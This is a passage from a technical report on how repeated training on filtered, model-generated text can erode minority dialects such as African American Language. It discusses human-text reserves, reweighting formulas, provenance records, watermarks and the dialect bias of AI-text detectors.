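Every recalibration compares the filter with a reference, such as approved texts, labels or an earlier measurement of the dialect's share. If the reference comes from the latest round, it already reflects the losses from earlier rounds.

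Year-to-year audits can miss such losses, as the image experiments by Wyllie and colleagues suggested. If a developer allows the dialect's share to fall by up to 5% from the previous year's corpus, a steady 5% decline passes every audit. Comparing each corpus with the first would reveal the decline in the second year.

A moving reference can also make the filter harsher. This can happen when a quality classifier learns to distinguish the last filtered corpus, used as the approved set, from a new crawl. If *r* = 0.8 and people write half of the new text, the filtered corpus has 80% of the original dialect share after one round, while the next crawl has 90%. Because dialect is now more common in the crawl than in the approved set, the classifier learns to mark it down, even if the first approved set contained as much dialect as the web did.

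The same thing could happen without any decision by the developer. When a language model rates pages for quality, its ratings depend partly on the text it was trained on. If the developer replaces the model each year with one trained on more heavily filtered text, the reference for good writing moves too.

A fixed set of human-written examples avoids this feedback, but it becomes outdated. Later slang will look unusual next to examples from 2026, and a filter tuned to them may start to penalize it. The developer can keep the old examples, add new ones chosen by speakers of the dialect, and report results on each set separately. A fixed set that covers only part of a language can also cause a steady loss.

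### Keeping the share but losing the variety

In the bell-curve example, separate cutoffs kept the top 30% of each variety. This preserved the dialect's share, but the standard deviation of the surviving dialect texts' scores was only 51% of the original. Suppose each new model reproduces this narrower range as a new bell curve, its output replaces the old text, and the developer resets the cutoff to keep the top 30% again. The standard deviation then falls to 14% of the original after three rounds and 4% after five, although *r* equals 1 throughout.

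Keeping the older text slows this down. Qiao and colleagues proved that it may not be enough. They were thinking of hospitals and banks that cannot share their records, so that each one judges synthetic data by comparing it with its own limited sample. Their mathematical version repeats four steps:

1. Fit a bell curve, in any number of dimensions, to all the data collected so far, including the original real data.
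2. Draw new samples from that curve.
3. Score the samples by a rule that favors those near a fixed target, and keep a set fraction with the highest scores.
4. Add the selected samples to the pool.

Without the selection in step 3, the pool keeps nearly all of its variance (the square of the standard deviation). With 100 new samples per round, the formula gives a long-run average of 98% of that variance. With selection, the pool's average moves to the target and its variance falls to zero, even though nobody discards any data.

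The theorem also gives a rate. After *t* rounds, the total variance is at most proportional to

*t*^(−*ψ*),

where *ψ* is a positive number that measures how much the selection narrows each new batch. The reason is similar to the one behind the slow decline of an accumulating pool in the simple model. The batch added in round *t* makes up about 1/*t* of the pool, so it reduces the pool's variance by a fraction of roughly *ψ*/*t*. Those reductions get smaller, but they add up without limit.

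In one dimension, with the pool's average already at the target, a filter that keeps the nearest 90% of samples has a *ψ* of about 0.38, so the variance falls by a little more than half when the number of rounds increases tenfold. A filter that keeps only the nearest 30% has a *ψ* of about 0.95, so the same increase cuts the variance by almost nine-tenths.

Resetting the cutoff every round does not prevent the collapse as long as the scores keep favoring the same narrow target. The process already resets it, because the filter keeps the same fraction of the latest samples each round. The theorem does not cover moving the target, but doing so would not necessarily help. In the one-dimensional example, a developer who moved the target to the pool's current average each round would lose variance at the same rate.

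### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires data that follow a bell curve and a score that peaks at the target. A filter that prefers higher scores, with no ideal point, does not meet the second condition. The process must also start and stay close enough to the target for selection to keep pulling it inward.

For dialects, the most important assumption is that no new human text arrives after the start, because such text would add variety in every round. In the one-dimensional example with the lenient filter, if people wrote 10% of each batch and their text skipped the filter, the variance would settle at about 23% of its original level instead of falling to zero.

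Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on data that do not follow a single bell curve. In one simulation, the data formed several clusters of unequal size, which is closer to a language with a minority dialect. The table shows the smallest cluster's share of the data after 200 rounds.

| New samples per round | Earlier data kept, no selection | Earlier data kept, selection | Earlier data discarded, selection |
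|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| 300 | 21% | 17% | 0% |
| 500 | 24% | 16% | 1% |

When the pool kept its earlier data, the smallest cluster ended up 20% to 41% smaller with selection than without it, but it survived. The overall spread of the data fell much further, to between 7% and 14% of its original level. A group can therefore keep most of its share while the data lose most of their variety. Generating more samples did not prevent the loss. These clusters were far larger than a dialect that makes up a thousandth of a corpus, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen to one that small.

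The researchers also ran a small language test, repeatedly training Llama-2-7B on its own output using a collection of news articles and summaries. A filter kept the outputs whose wording overlapped most with reference texts about technology. On other topics, the model did worse than one trained on randomly chosen outputs, and the gap appeared in the early rounds. The experiment filtered by topic rather than dialect, but it shows that a narrow reference can do more harm than having no quality filter.

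### A shared reference

Their remedy is to judge new data against several references at once. Ten parties each hold some real data, and together they build stand-ins for their datasets without sharing the originals. The researchers tried two versions. One combines everything into a single average reference. The other scores each sample against every party's stand-in and chooses a set that serves all the parties, giving progressively less credit to samples that resemble those already chosen for the same party.

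Both were tested on image generators over ten rounds, with each party holding an unbalanced mix of images. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. "Image error" is a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, and "coverage" is the fraction of real images that fall within the generator's range.

| How the samples were chosen | Image error (lower is better) | Coverage (higher is better) |
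|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Nearest to the average of one party's images | 116 | 0.35 |
| Single shared average | 85 | 0.57 |
| Separate scores from all parties | 71 | 0.58 |

Selection using one party's images as the reference did worse than random choice, while both shared methods did better. But on photographs of faces, which resemble one another more, the same one-party method beat random choice.

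These results are encouraging, but they do not establish a limit on the loss. The proofs about the remedy show that the calculation of the shared reference converges, not that variety stops falling over repeated rounds. Qiao and colleagues also warn that if most of the parties share a bias, the shared reference will enforce it.

For dialects, the parties could be newspapers, oral history archives and community websites, each with its own collection of human writing or speech. If ten parties' collections were weighted equally, a dialect archive would have a tenth of the influence, even if the dialect made up only a thousandth of the web. Separate scores seem safer than a single average, because the averaging method moves the datasets toward points between them, and a reference halfway between AAL and WME might favor text that resembles neither.

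## How much human text must be held in reserve, and how long does it last?

A human-text reserve is a store of human-written text that the developer mixes into training in every round. It limits how much of the training data has passed through earlier models, so the filter's bias compounds less, although the filter itself remains uncorrected.

The amount needed depends on the filter and on what the reserve contains. With *r* = 0.8, a reserve with an ordinary mix of text must make up about 38% of every round's training data to keep a dialect at three-quarters of its original share. A reserve of mostly dialect text can be far smaller, but many dialects have little such text.

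### Diluted reserves, constant weights and fresh text

In the simplest design, the developer collects human text once, keeps it and adds a batch of model text each round. The reserve stays intact but shrinks as a share of the pool, to a tenth after nine batches of its own size. In the simple model, the dialect's share of the pool never stops falling.

Dilution also reduces how much of the original text each model is trained on. A developer with a fixed computing budget can't use a pool that grows forever, so it might train each model on a random sample of constant size. If C4 without its block list were the reserve, a sample of C4's size would at first include all 447,032 documents labeled AAL. After nine added batches, it would include about 45,000 of them.

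Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested random sampling of this kind, without a biased filter, in five settings ranging from bell curves to small language models. Error on real data usually leveled off, but it grew more than when models trained on the whole pool and less than when developers discarded old data.

The developer can avoid dilution by giving the reserve a constant weight, *w*, so that it supplies the same fraction of the training data in every round, however large the pool becomes. The developer can also collect fresh human text each round (the quantity *h* in the simple model). Fresh text brings in new words and writers, but it has to pass through the filter unless the developer exempts it, and someone has to check that people wrote it.

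### A reserve with a constant weight

Suppose the reserve skips the filter and contains the dialect at a share *p*ᴿ. The rest of each round's data is filtered model text. The dialect's share then follows

*p*(*t*+1) = *w* · *p*ᴿ + (1 − *w*) · *r* · *p*(*t*),

and settles at

*p*\* = *w* · *p*ᴿ / (1 − (1 − *w*) · *r*).

If *r* = 0.8 and the reserve contains the dialect at its original share, *p*₀, the dialect settles at 36% of that share when *w* = 0.1 and at 68% when *w* = 0.3. The table gives the weight *w* needed to reach a chosen level.

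| Long-run dialect share, relative to *p*₀ | Weight needed if *r* = 0.8 | Weight needed if *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 75% | 38% | 13% |
| 90% | 64% | 31% |

A human-text reserve works much better alongside a recalibrated filter. On its own, the reserve has to supply nearly two-thirds of the data to preserve nine-tenths of the dialect's share.

The developer should also store the reserve unfiltered. If a filter with *r* = 0.8 has already been applied to the reserve once, a weight of 0.1 keeps only 29% of the original share instead of 36%. Public corpora are convenient reserves, but most have already been filtered. With C4, whose block list has an *r* of about 0.62, the figure would fall to 22%.

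Choosing what goes into the reserve can achieve more than making it bigger. With *w* = 0.1, a reserve that contains the dialect at 2.8 times its original share keeps the dialect at *p*₀. If AAL's original share is 0.11%, the reserve needs to be about 0.3% AAL, or about 2.3% with *w* = 0.01. In both cases the reserve puts back roughly what the filter takes out, which makes it similar to a minimum quota filled from text of known human origin.

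The reserve matters less when some of the other data is also fresh human text, as it usually will be. Suppose the reserve has a weight of 0.1 and an ordinary mix of text. If a tenth of the remaining data is fresh human text that passes through the filter, the reserve raises the resting point from 29% to 49%. If that share is 70%, the reserve raises the resting point only from 74% to 77%.

### Why keeping everything works without a filter

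The argument for simply keeping old text rests on theorems about random error. One of them, by Kazdan and colleagues, covers the repeated bell-curve fitting described earlier, without the biased selection. If each round adds *n* new samples, the variance settles on average at its original value multiplied by

sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*).

The factor is 0.84 for *n* = 10, 0.98 for *n* = 100 and 0.998 for *n* = 1,000. A sample loses roughly 1.64/*n* of its variance, so a dialect's features are more likely to be lost when it has ten examples per round than when it has a thousand.

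The number 1.64 is π²/6, which also appears in results about prediction error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes an earlier proof that, in linear regression, when every model trains on all the data so far, the excess error is at most π²/6 times that of a model trained on the original human data, however many rounds follow.

Estimating an average shows why the total error has a limit. The *k*th batch makes up 1/*k* of the pool, so a random error in that batch shifts the pool's average by 1/*k* of that error and adds 1/*k*² units to the expected squared error. Over many batches, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches π²/6. If each batch replaced the previous one, every round would add one unit, and the total would grow without limit.

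This argument fails when the filter is biased, because the filter's errors all point the same way. They shrink in proportion to 1/*k* rather than 1/*k*², so their sum grows without limit, as in Qiao and colleagues' theorem on biased selection.

This helps with a dispute over whether old human text prevents collapse or only postpones it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) challenges an earlier conclusion that fixed real data merely delay the decline of image generators, arguing that the evidence on both sides fits a plateau better. Kazdan and colleagues later found the same pattern when they repeatedly trained Google's Gemma 2 models on about 12,500 examples of responses to instructions. Loss on real data rose when each round's output replaced the old data and stayed stable when the output was added to it. However, a diluted reserve only delays the loss of a dialect under a biased filter,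 while a reserve with a constant weight produces a plateau.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that adding a little synthetic data reduced error when real data were scarce, apparently by filling gaps between the real examples, but that any amount increased error when real data were plentiful. Human text in a small dialect is scarce, so a few generated texts might help at first, provided that the model can write the dialect well.

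### The golden-ratio weight

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, calculated how much weight to give human text when a developer collects some in every round. In their setup, the developer has only the newest human batch and the latest model's output, because privacy rules or other limits prevent keeping older human data. If *k* is the amount of human data divided by the amount of synthetic data, the best constant weight on the human part is

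*w*\* = (√(*k*² + 4*k*) − *k*) / 2.

With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, the best weight is 0.618, or 1 divided by the golden ratio. In simulations with 100 human and 100 synthetic samples per round, the best weight was about 0.62 for several kinds of statistical model.

Even when human data are available, giving some weight to the previous model's synthetic output reduces the random error of relying on one human batch, because that model carries information from earlier human batches that the developer no longer has.

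The table compares the best weight with counting every text equally. Error is relative to training on the newest human batch alone. The last column adds a filter with *r* = 0.8 that removes dialect from the model text but not from the human text. The theorem does not include this filter.

| Human share of the data | Best weight on human text | Error with the best weight | Error with equal counting | Dialect share with the best weight, relative to *p*₀ |
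|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 35% |

When human text is scarce, the formula gives it much more weight than its share of the data, which helps the dialect. With 10% human text, the formula leaves the dialect at 66%, compared with 36% if all text counted equally.

But the weight that minimizes random error is too low for a dialect under a biased filter. If filtering shifts the model text by a fixed amount each round, the total shift settles at (1 − *w*)/*w* times that amount. The multiplier is 0.62 for equal amounts of human and synthetic text, 2.5 with 10% human text and 9.5 with 1%. In the bottom row of the table, the estimate with the lowest random error also loses the most dialect.

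The result also assumes that the developer can tell human text from machine text, that the weight is the same in every round, and that people's language does not change. He et al. also note that the long-run error would keep shrinking if the developer could retain all the past human data. The golden-ratio weight is therefore a rule for developers who have to delete their human text, and those who can keep it should.

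### How small can the human share be?

A fixed reserve used in every round is the setting of a theorem by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*. Each model trains on a mixture of the original real data, with share *w*, and the previous model's output. Their bound on the model's error includes several terms, and the one for drift between generations is proportional to

*d* · (1 − (1 − *w*)ᵗ) / *w*,

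where *d* is the distance between a model's training data and its output in a single round, and *t* is the number of rounds. With *w* = 0.1, the multiplier on *d* is 6.5 after ten rounds and never exceeds 10. As *w* approaches zero, it approaches *t*, so the drift grows with every round. This resembles the simple model's rule of thumb, which also divides a one-round loss by the human share.

The bound also requires what Fu and colleagues call recursive stability, which means that changing one example in the original data should barely change the output after many generations, and the effect should shrink as the dataset grows. They prove this for transformers, the design behind most language models, in a simplified form of learning from examples in a prompt. It is unknown whether it holds for a large model trained on web text.

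The theorem does not include a filter. A developer could count the filter's effect as part of *d*, but the bound would then have the same weakness as Taori and Hashimoto's, because it limits the absolute change, which can be larger than a rare dialect's entire share.

An earlier theoretical paper, *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the timing of the reserve matters. The researchers studied small diffusion models, a type of image generator, and found two ways to control the error when successive generations train only on synthetic data. The developer can increase the sample size with the fourth power of the number of generations, or roughly 10,000 times as much data by the tenth. Alternatively, the developer can bring real data back in the last generation, at a share on the order of (*i* − 1)/*i* after *i*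 generations, or about nine-tenths after ten.

The simple dialect model gives a similar answer. After ten rounds of model text with *r* = 0.8, restoring 90% of the dialect's share in a single round would take a reserve with a weight of about 89%. A weight of 64% in every round would have kept the share from falling that far. A developer who waits for visible damage before using the reserve will need more of it.

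Other conditions are much stricter. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyzes a simple word-prediction model that trains on real and synthetic text in each generation. It proves that enough real data prevents total collapse, but it guarantees that word frequencies stay close to the originals only if the amount of synthetic text grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of real text. The natural logarithm of a trillion is about 28, so a trillion real words would permit a few dozen synthetic ones at most, which is unworkable for a web-scale pipeline. However, the bound doesn't show that harm begins above that amount.

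### Can even a little machine text do harm?

The most serious challenge to a small reserve comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They analyzed linear regression on a mixture of real data and synthetic data that follow a slightly different rule. With plenty of data, the error is approximately

*σ*² · *d*/*n* + *q*² · *c*².

Here *n* is the number of examples, *d* is the number of values the model must learn, *σ*² is the noise, *q* is the synthetic fraction and *c*² measures how far the synthetic rule is from the real one. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at *q*²*c*² unless *q* falls toward zero.

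This is "collapse" in an unusual sense, since the model can still be very good. If *σ*² and *c*² both equal 1, a mixture with 1% synthetic data has a floor of 0.0001, which matters only once there are about 10,000 examples per value the model has to learn. With half the data synthetic, the floor is 0.25 and matters from about four examples per value. Dohmatob and colleagues also show that a fixed weighting of real and synthetic data doesn't remove the floor. With enough data, the best weight on the synthetic part is zero.

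He and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that some weight on synthetic data always helps. The results differ because He and colleagues assume that the previous model's errors are random and shrink as the sample size grows, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic data contain an error that never shrinks.

A dialect-biased filter belongs with the second case because it removes the same fraction of dialect text from a trillion words as from a million. If a developer doubles the corpus but keeps *w* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.8, an ordinary reserve still holds the dialect at 36% of its original share.

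Dohmatob and colleagues' language experiment is weaker evidence than their theorem because it compared two kinds of machine text. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on children's stories written by a larger language model, and mixed in stories generated by another GPT-2. Moderate amounts of the GPT-2 stories slowed improvement as the training data grew.

A much larger experiment shows that a moderate amount of machine text can be useful. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, on as many as 200 billion tokens. Some of the text came from an unfiltered web crawl. The rest was either web pages that a model had rephrased or textbook chapters that it had written.

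With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style text alone did notably worse than web text. Mixing in one-third textbook-style text eventually helped, but two-thirds did harm. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%.

The experiment covered a single round, so it did not measure compounding. It also measured loss on general English collections, such as Wikipedia articles, where losing a dialect would barely change the result. One of the two rephrasing styles was clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's. A model told to write this way will probably turn a page in AAL into WME. If it did so every time, a mixture with one-third rephrased text would lose a third of its AAL before any filter ran. The mixture with the best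 average loss could therefore be bad for dialects, and keeping 70% human text would not compensate for that.

### How much dialect text is available?

The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) is the best-known public collection of AAL speech. It contains recordings of more than 220 interviews, with transcripts totaling well over a million words. Linguists documented who the speakers were and where they lived, so the corpus avoids most of the labeling errors that affect web text.

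CORAAL is tiny by the standards of language-model training. In a corpus of a trillion words with an original AAL share of 0.11%, a filter with *r* = 0.8 removes the equivalent of about 220 million words of AAL relative to WME. Even if CORAAL had two million words and the developer used each of them four times, it would replace less than 4% of that loss. A collection of this size is more useful for testing models and training dialect identifiers than as the reserve.

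Old web crawls hold far more. An unfiltered archive contains the dialect at about *p*₀, and a filter with *r* = 0.8 removes a fifth of the dialect text. The archive's dialect text can therefore fill the gap in a corpus five times the archive's size, or twenty times if the developer uses each text four times. With a filter as biased as C4's block list, four uses would cover a corpus about ten times the archive's size. If the labels were right, RedPajama-v2's roughly 37 million documents labeled AAL would be enough for even the largest training runs.

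### How often a reserve can be repeated

A common rule of thumb is that text can be used four times. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study in which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but each pass after that added less. In the formula they fitted, ten passes are equivalent to one pass over about 8 times as much text, and forty passes to one pass over about 15 times as much. The limit is about 16 times, however many passes are made.

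Those models were trained repeatedly on their whole dataset. With a dialect reserve, the developer would repeat a small part of the data much more often than the rest, which may be worse. In a 2022 study by Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, an 800-million-parameter model was trained on 0.1% of its data 100 times, so the repeated text made up a tenth of its training. It performed about as well as a model half its size. Repeating selected text can also help, as the *FineWeb2* team found with web pages, but the number of repeats has to stay modest.

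These limits apply to one model's training. A developer who trains each new model from scratch can use the same reserve every round, since the new model has never seen it. If the developer instead continues training the previous model, the passes over the reserve add up across rounds.

A reserve is more likely to run out because the training corpus grows. Suppose a reserve supplies 10% of the first round's data in a single pass, and the corpus doubles each round. Keeping the reserve's weight at 10% takes two passes in the second round, four in the third and eight in the fourth. After that, the developer has to find more human text, accept more repetition or let the weight fall, which dilutes the reserve.

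### Archives from before generated text became common

Several organizations hold large amounts of text from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Common Crawl's snapshots go back to 2008, and the Internet Archive has saved web pages since 1996. The Library of Congress has an archive of public tweets from 2006 to 2017, although access has long been restricted. Social media companies hold, and control access to, the informal writing in which dialect is most common.

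Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose work popularized the term "model collapse", argued in *Nature* in 2024 that developers need continued access to original human data. John Graham-Cumming, a programmer, keeps an online catalog of sources that predate AI-generated text. He named it after low-background steel, which was made before nuclear tests contaminated the air and is used in sensitive instruments. Projects like this preserve human text in general. A dialect reserve would also need people who know the dialect to identify the text written in it.

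An early date doesn't guarantee human authorship either, as the machine-translated patents and apparently machine-written AAL in C4 illustrate.

### When the reserve grows old

A reserve becomes outdated as dialects change. In the 1980s, Guy Bailey and Natalie Maynor found that Black children in Texas used the habitual "be" before verbs ending in "-ing", as in "they be running", much more than elderly speakers did. A reserve built from the older speakers' interviews would have underrepresented a construction that is now among the best-known features of AAL. CORAAL covers speakers born between 1888 and 2005, which makes it valuable for studying change but a poor match for how people write today.

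Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models became worse at predicting news and scientific papers the longer after the training period these were published. Slang probably goes out of date faster than either.

In the simple model, a fixed reserve can keep a dialect's outdated expressions in the training data and make its new ones rarer. Suppose the reserve has a weight of 0.1, a tenth of the remaining data is fresh human text, and *r* = 0.8. After the developer freezes the reserve, speakers completely replace one expression with another. The old expression settles at 28% of its former share of the training data. The new one reaches only 20% of the share it would have in unfiltered human text, compared with 29% without the reserve.

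If half the remaining data were fresh human text, the new expression would reach 56% and the old one would drop to 16%. Fresh text is mainly what keeps the dialect current, while the reserve protects rare forms that are still in use. A developer can get some of both benefits by adding newly collected human text to the reserve every round, recording its date, and giving recent text more weight. Speakers of the dialect would have to help decide which older forms are still in use.

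## Can provenance tags keep machine text out of the human share?

Provenance tags can keep some machine text out of the human share, but as of late 2026 they cannot reliably separate human from machine writing across a web crawl. Developers can tell whether a person or a model wrote a text from records made at the time of writing or collection, watermarks that AI companies add to model output, or detectors that classify text by its wording. Records give the best evidence for dialect text but cover little of it. Detectors can score any text, but some reject human dialect text more often than human standard text, so using them can add another round of biased filtering.

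### What goes wrong without tags

A minimum quota sets only the number of documents in a dialect, so machine text can help fill it if the imitation is good enough to pass the dialect identifier. Machine-written AAL already appears in C4. Suppose models write 90% of the documents in an AAL quota, and each model uses a certain rare construction only 80% as often as the text it learned from. The quota is still met in every round, but the construction's frequency within it falls until it levels off at 36% of the original.

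A human-text reserve fails in the same way if the developer keeps adding imitations to it. Reweighting gives imitations more weight along with the real text, and a recalibrated filter learns from any imitations among its reference examples.

A developer who knows that a person wrote a text may still not know its dialect or have permission to use it. If a social media manager imitates AAL for a brand, the tag "human" would be correct, even though few native speakers would write that text. A transcript of a real conversation may come with terms that rule out training a commercial model. Tags therefore need entries for origin, dialect and permission, and someone has to check each one separately.

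### Records from the time of writing or collection

An interviewer who records a conversation and notes who spoke, where and when has direct evidence that a person produced the words. The interviews in CORAAL are documented this way. A crawl date is weaker evidence, since even pages crawled before chatbots existed may contain machine translation.

Software can also attach records such as Content Credentials, which are signed metadata that follow an open standard from C2PA, an industry coalition. The signature lets anyone check who issued the record and whether the file has changed since. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company attaches these credentials to images and other supported files that its Claude models generate. The credentials are attached to the file, so they are lost when someone copies a paragraph into a forum post. Screenshots and format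 conversion can also strip them.

Keeping only text with a record of human origin would be a severe filter. Newspapers can document their authors, but people who write dialect on forums usually have nobody to do this for them. If 20% of standard text and 5% of dialect text had such a record, the rule would keep dialect at a quarter of the rate of standard text (*r* = 0.25). Records are more useful for building a reserve, where a developer can choose documented dialect collections, than for screening a whole crawl.

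### Watermarks in model output

A language model often has several equally natural ways to continue a sentence. According to The Free Press Journal, Claude's watermark uses a secret mathematical key to guide the choice among them, in place of ordinary randomness. Anyone with the matching detector key can check whether a text fits the resulting pattern.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. In a simplified watermark, a key randomly divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favors one of them. A person who doesn't know the key picks from the favored half about 50% of the time. Suppose the model does so 60% of the time. In 1,000 words, it uses about 600 favored words where a person would use about 500, a gap of more than six standard deviations. In 30 words, the gap is only three words, or about one standard deviation, which could easily be chance.

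In this design, false alarms should not depend much on dialect. The key divides words at random, so a person writing AAL should use words from the favored half about as often as a person writing WME. Repetitive text such as song lyrics is a possible exception because the same few word choices are counted many times. These expectations are inferred from the design, not measured.

A watermark shows that a model processed a text, but not whether the model wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. The same could happen to someone who asks Claude to proofread a story in AAL. If a developer deletes all marked text, the dataset would lose a story that a person wrote, but if the developer keeps it, Claude may have already replaced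 some of the dialect.

The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence of who wrote a text. Some models don't add one, and short passages give too weak a signal. Heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can also remove the mark. A developer who counts all unmarked text as human will therefore overestimate the human share, *h*.

Reading the marks also requires access to a detector. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, media organizations, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Commercial developers who want to clean a web crawl are not among the groups it names. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, notes that other AI companies will have their own watermarks, so a thorough check would need a detector for each.

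### Training with a detector's estimates

A detector needs no cooperation from the company whose model produced the text. Some detectors are classifiers trained on human and machine examples, while others measure how predictable a text is. Both produce estimates. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts detectors with plagiarism checkers, which can point to the copied source. A detector gives only a verdict and a score, so nobody can check its evidence.

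Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether such estimates are good enough to protect a chain of models. They used Wikipedia passages and two small language models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). The first model in each chain trained on human passages, then generated a new second half for each passage from its first half. The next model trained on a mixture of these texts and human ones, and so on for nine rounds. Each new model started from the same pretrained version, not from its predecessor.

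The researchers trained a ModernBERT classifier to detect machine text, using human text and the output of 27 language models. It was right 94.8% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86.1% of the time on unfamiliar sources and output from GPT-4, which it had not seen. The researchers then drew a new training set from the mixture at random, giving each text a lower chance of selection the more likely it was to be machine-written, rather than deleting suspicious texts outright. The same text could appear up to ten times.

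After the ninth round, the chains with the detector had lower perplexity on human text than chains trained on the whole mixture. This held in all twelve setups, which varied the model, the decoding method and the mixture of data. Perplexity was 1.5% to 7.4% lower in eleven setups and 25.7% lower in the other. When the mixture was half human, the method also did better than training on the human half alone. Some of that advantage may come from extra training, because the new training set was 1.5 times as large as the mixture and so three times as large as its human half. In three of the six SmolLM2 setups, however, the model's output resembled human text less than it did without the detector.

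The weighting itself could harm a dialect. Drayson and colleagues made a text's chance of selection roughly proportional to

(1 − *q*)^7.5,

where *q* is the detector's estimated probability that a machine wrote it. Suppose *q* is 10% for human standard text and 20% for human dialect text. The detector is right about both, but the method selects the dialect text only 0.41 times as often. The experiment could not have revealed such an effect because Wikipedia articles contain almost no dialect.

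### Screening whole collections

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring collections instead of individual texts, so that errors about single documents can average out. The method measures vocabulary variety, how quickly the frequencies of rarer word sequences fall off, and how much three small language models disagree about each text's predictability. The score is the distance between these measurements and those of human text from before chatbots were common, adjusted for how much the measurements normally vary together.

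The evidence is still at toy scale. In a test on 36 collections of 20 documents each, the score's rank correlation with the true share of synthetic text was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97, but the researchers had written the synthetic text themselves in repetitive sentences, which made vocabulary an easy clue.

Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn. They mixed documents stating eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% synthetic, removed the text that scored as most suspicious, and trained a small model on the rest. The synthetic text was hand-written in one version and generated by a language model in the other. With nothing removed, the model recalled all eight facts in the first version and seven in the second, so there was little damage to repair. Removing 60% of the collection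 changed neither result. Removing 75%, more than the synthetic share, cut recall to six facts in the first version and five in the second, because the method had started deleting documents that contained the facts.

The researchers planned to train models on one another's output for several rounds but did not run that experiment, so *SynthSentry* provides no evidence yet on whether losses compound from round to round.

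A score based on distance from normal text also has a problem with dialects. If the reference is standard prose, a forum full of AAL may score as unusual no matter who wrote it. Separate references for each kind of text could help. In tests on human-style text from six domains, Myakala and colleagues gave each domain its own reference and aimed to flag 5% of documents. With a threshold based on just 15 documents, the method flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. With a threshold based on another 100 documents per domain, it flagged between 4% and 7% in every domain.

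Most of those documents came from templates, and the test left out writing by non-native speakers, a gap the researchers acknowledge. To apply the method to AAL, a developer would need AAL text already known to be human-written, which is scarce.

### How often do detectors reject human dialect text?

The best-known warning about biased detectors came from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the detectors labeled a large proportion of the essays as machine-written but rarely made that mistake with texts by native speakers. Liang's team attributed the errors to the students' simpler and more common words, because many detectors treat predictable text as a sign of a machine.

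According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, responded that its own tool showed a significant gap only in texts under 300 words. Even if the company's claim about its own product is true, the gap could still affect dialect writing, because much written AAL consists of social media posts far shorter than that.

The explanation for the TOEFL result also doesn't fully apply to AAL. A model trained mostly on standard English tends to predict AAL less accurately, so a detector that flags predictable text should, if anything, mislabel human-written AAL as machine text less often than it does standard English. A trained classifier could be biased in either direction, depending on its examples.

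*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) is the most direct recent test. The researchers, who work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, collected more than 200,000 human texts from different groups of writers. They had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrite each text in the same style, then ran four detectors on both versions. The AAL texts came from a collection of tweets. The table shows the share of each kind of text that three of the detectors labeled human, which is the share a data filter based on each detector would keep.

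| Detector | Human AAL kept | Human WME kept | *r* for human text | Machine AAL kept | Machine WME kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 20% | 35% | 0.57 | 34% | 12% |
| E5-small | 71% | 97% | 0.73 | 98% | About 100% |
| ZipPy | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | About 100% | About 100% |

Desklib's results are the most worrying because it kept a larger fraction of the imitations than of the real AAL. If a collection of AAL tweets were half human and half machine-written, filtering it with Desklib would reduce the human share to about 37%. The same filter would raise the human share of WME text from 50% to about 74%. E5-small removed less human AAL, but it removed almost no machine text in either variety. ZipPy, which classifies text by how well it compresses alongside machine-written examples, showed almost no dialect bias because it labeled nearly everything human.

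Desklib also kept only 26% of human text messages in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and E5-small kept only 35%. The fourth detector, Radar, kept less human AAL than human WME, but its reported results for dialect text contradict one another.

Results differed for longer texts. Among persuasive essays by US students, Desklib kept 87% of those by Black students and 86% of those by white students, while Radar kept 66% and 65%. This is evidence against a general racial bias in the two tools, but not against a dialect bias, since Black students may write school essays in standard English. Desklib did keep a smaller share of essays by students still learning English (77%) than by other students (85%).

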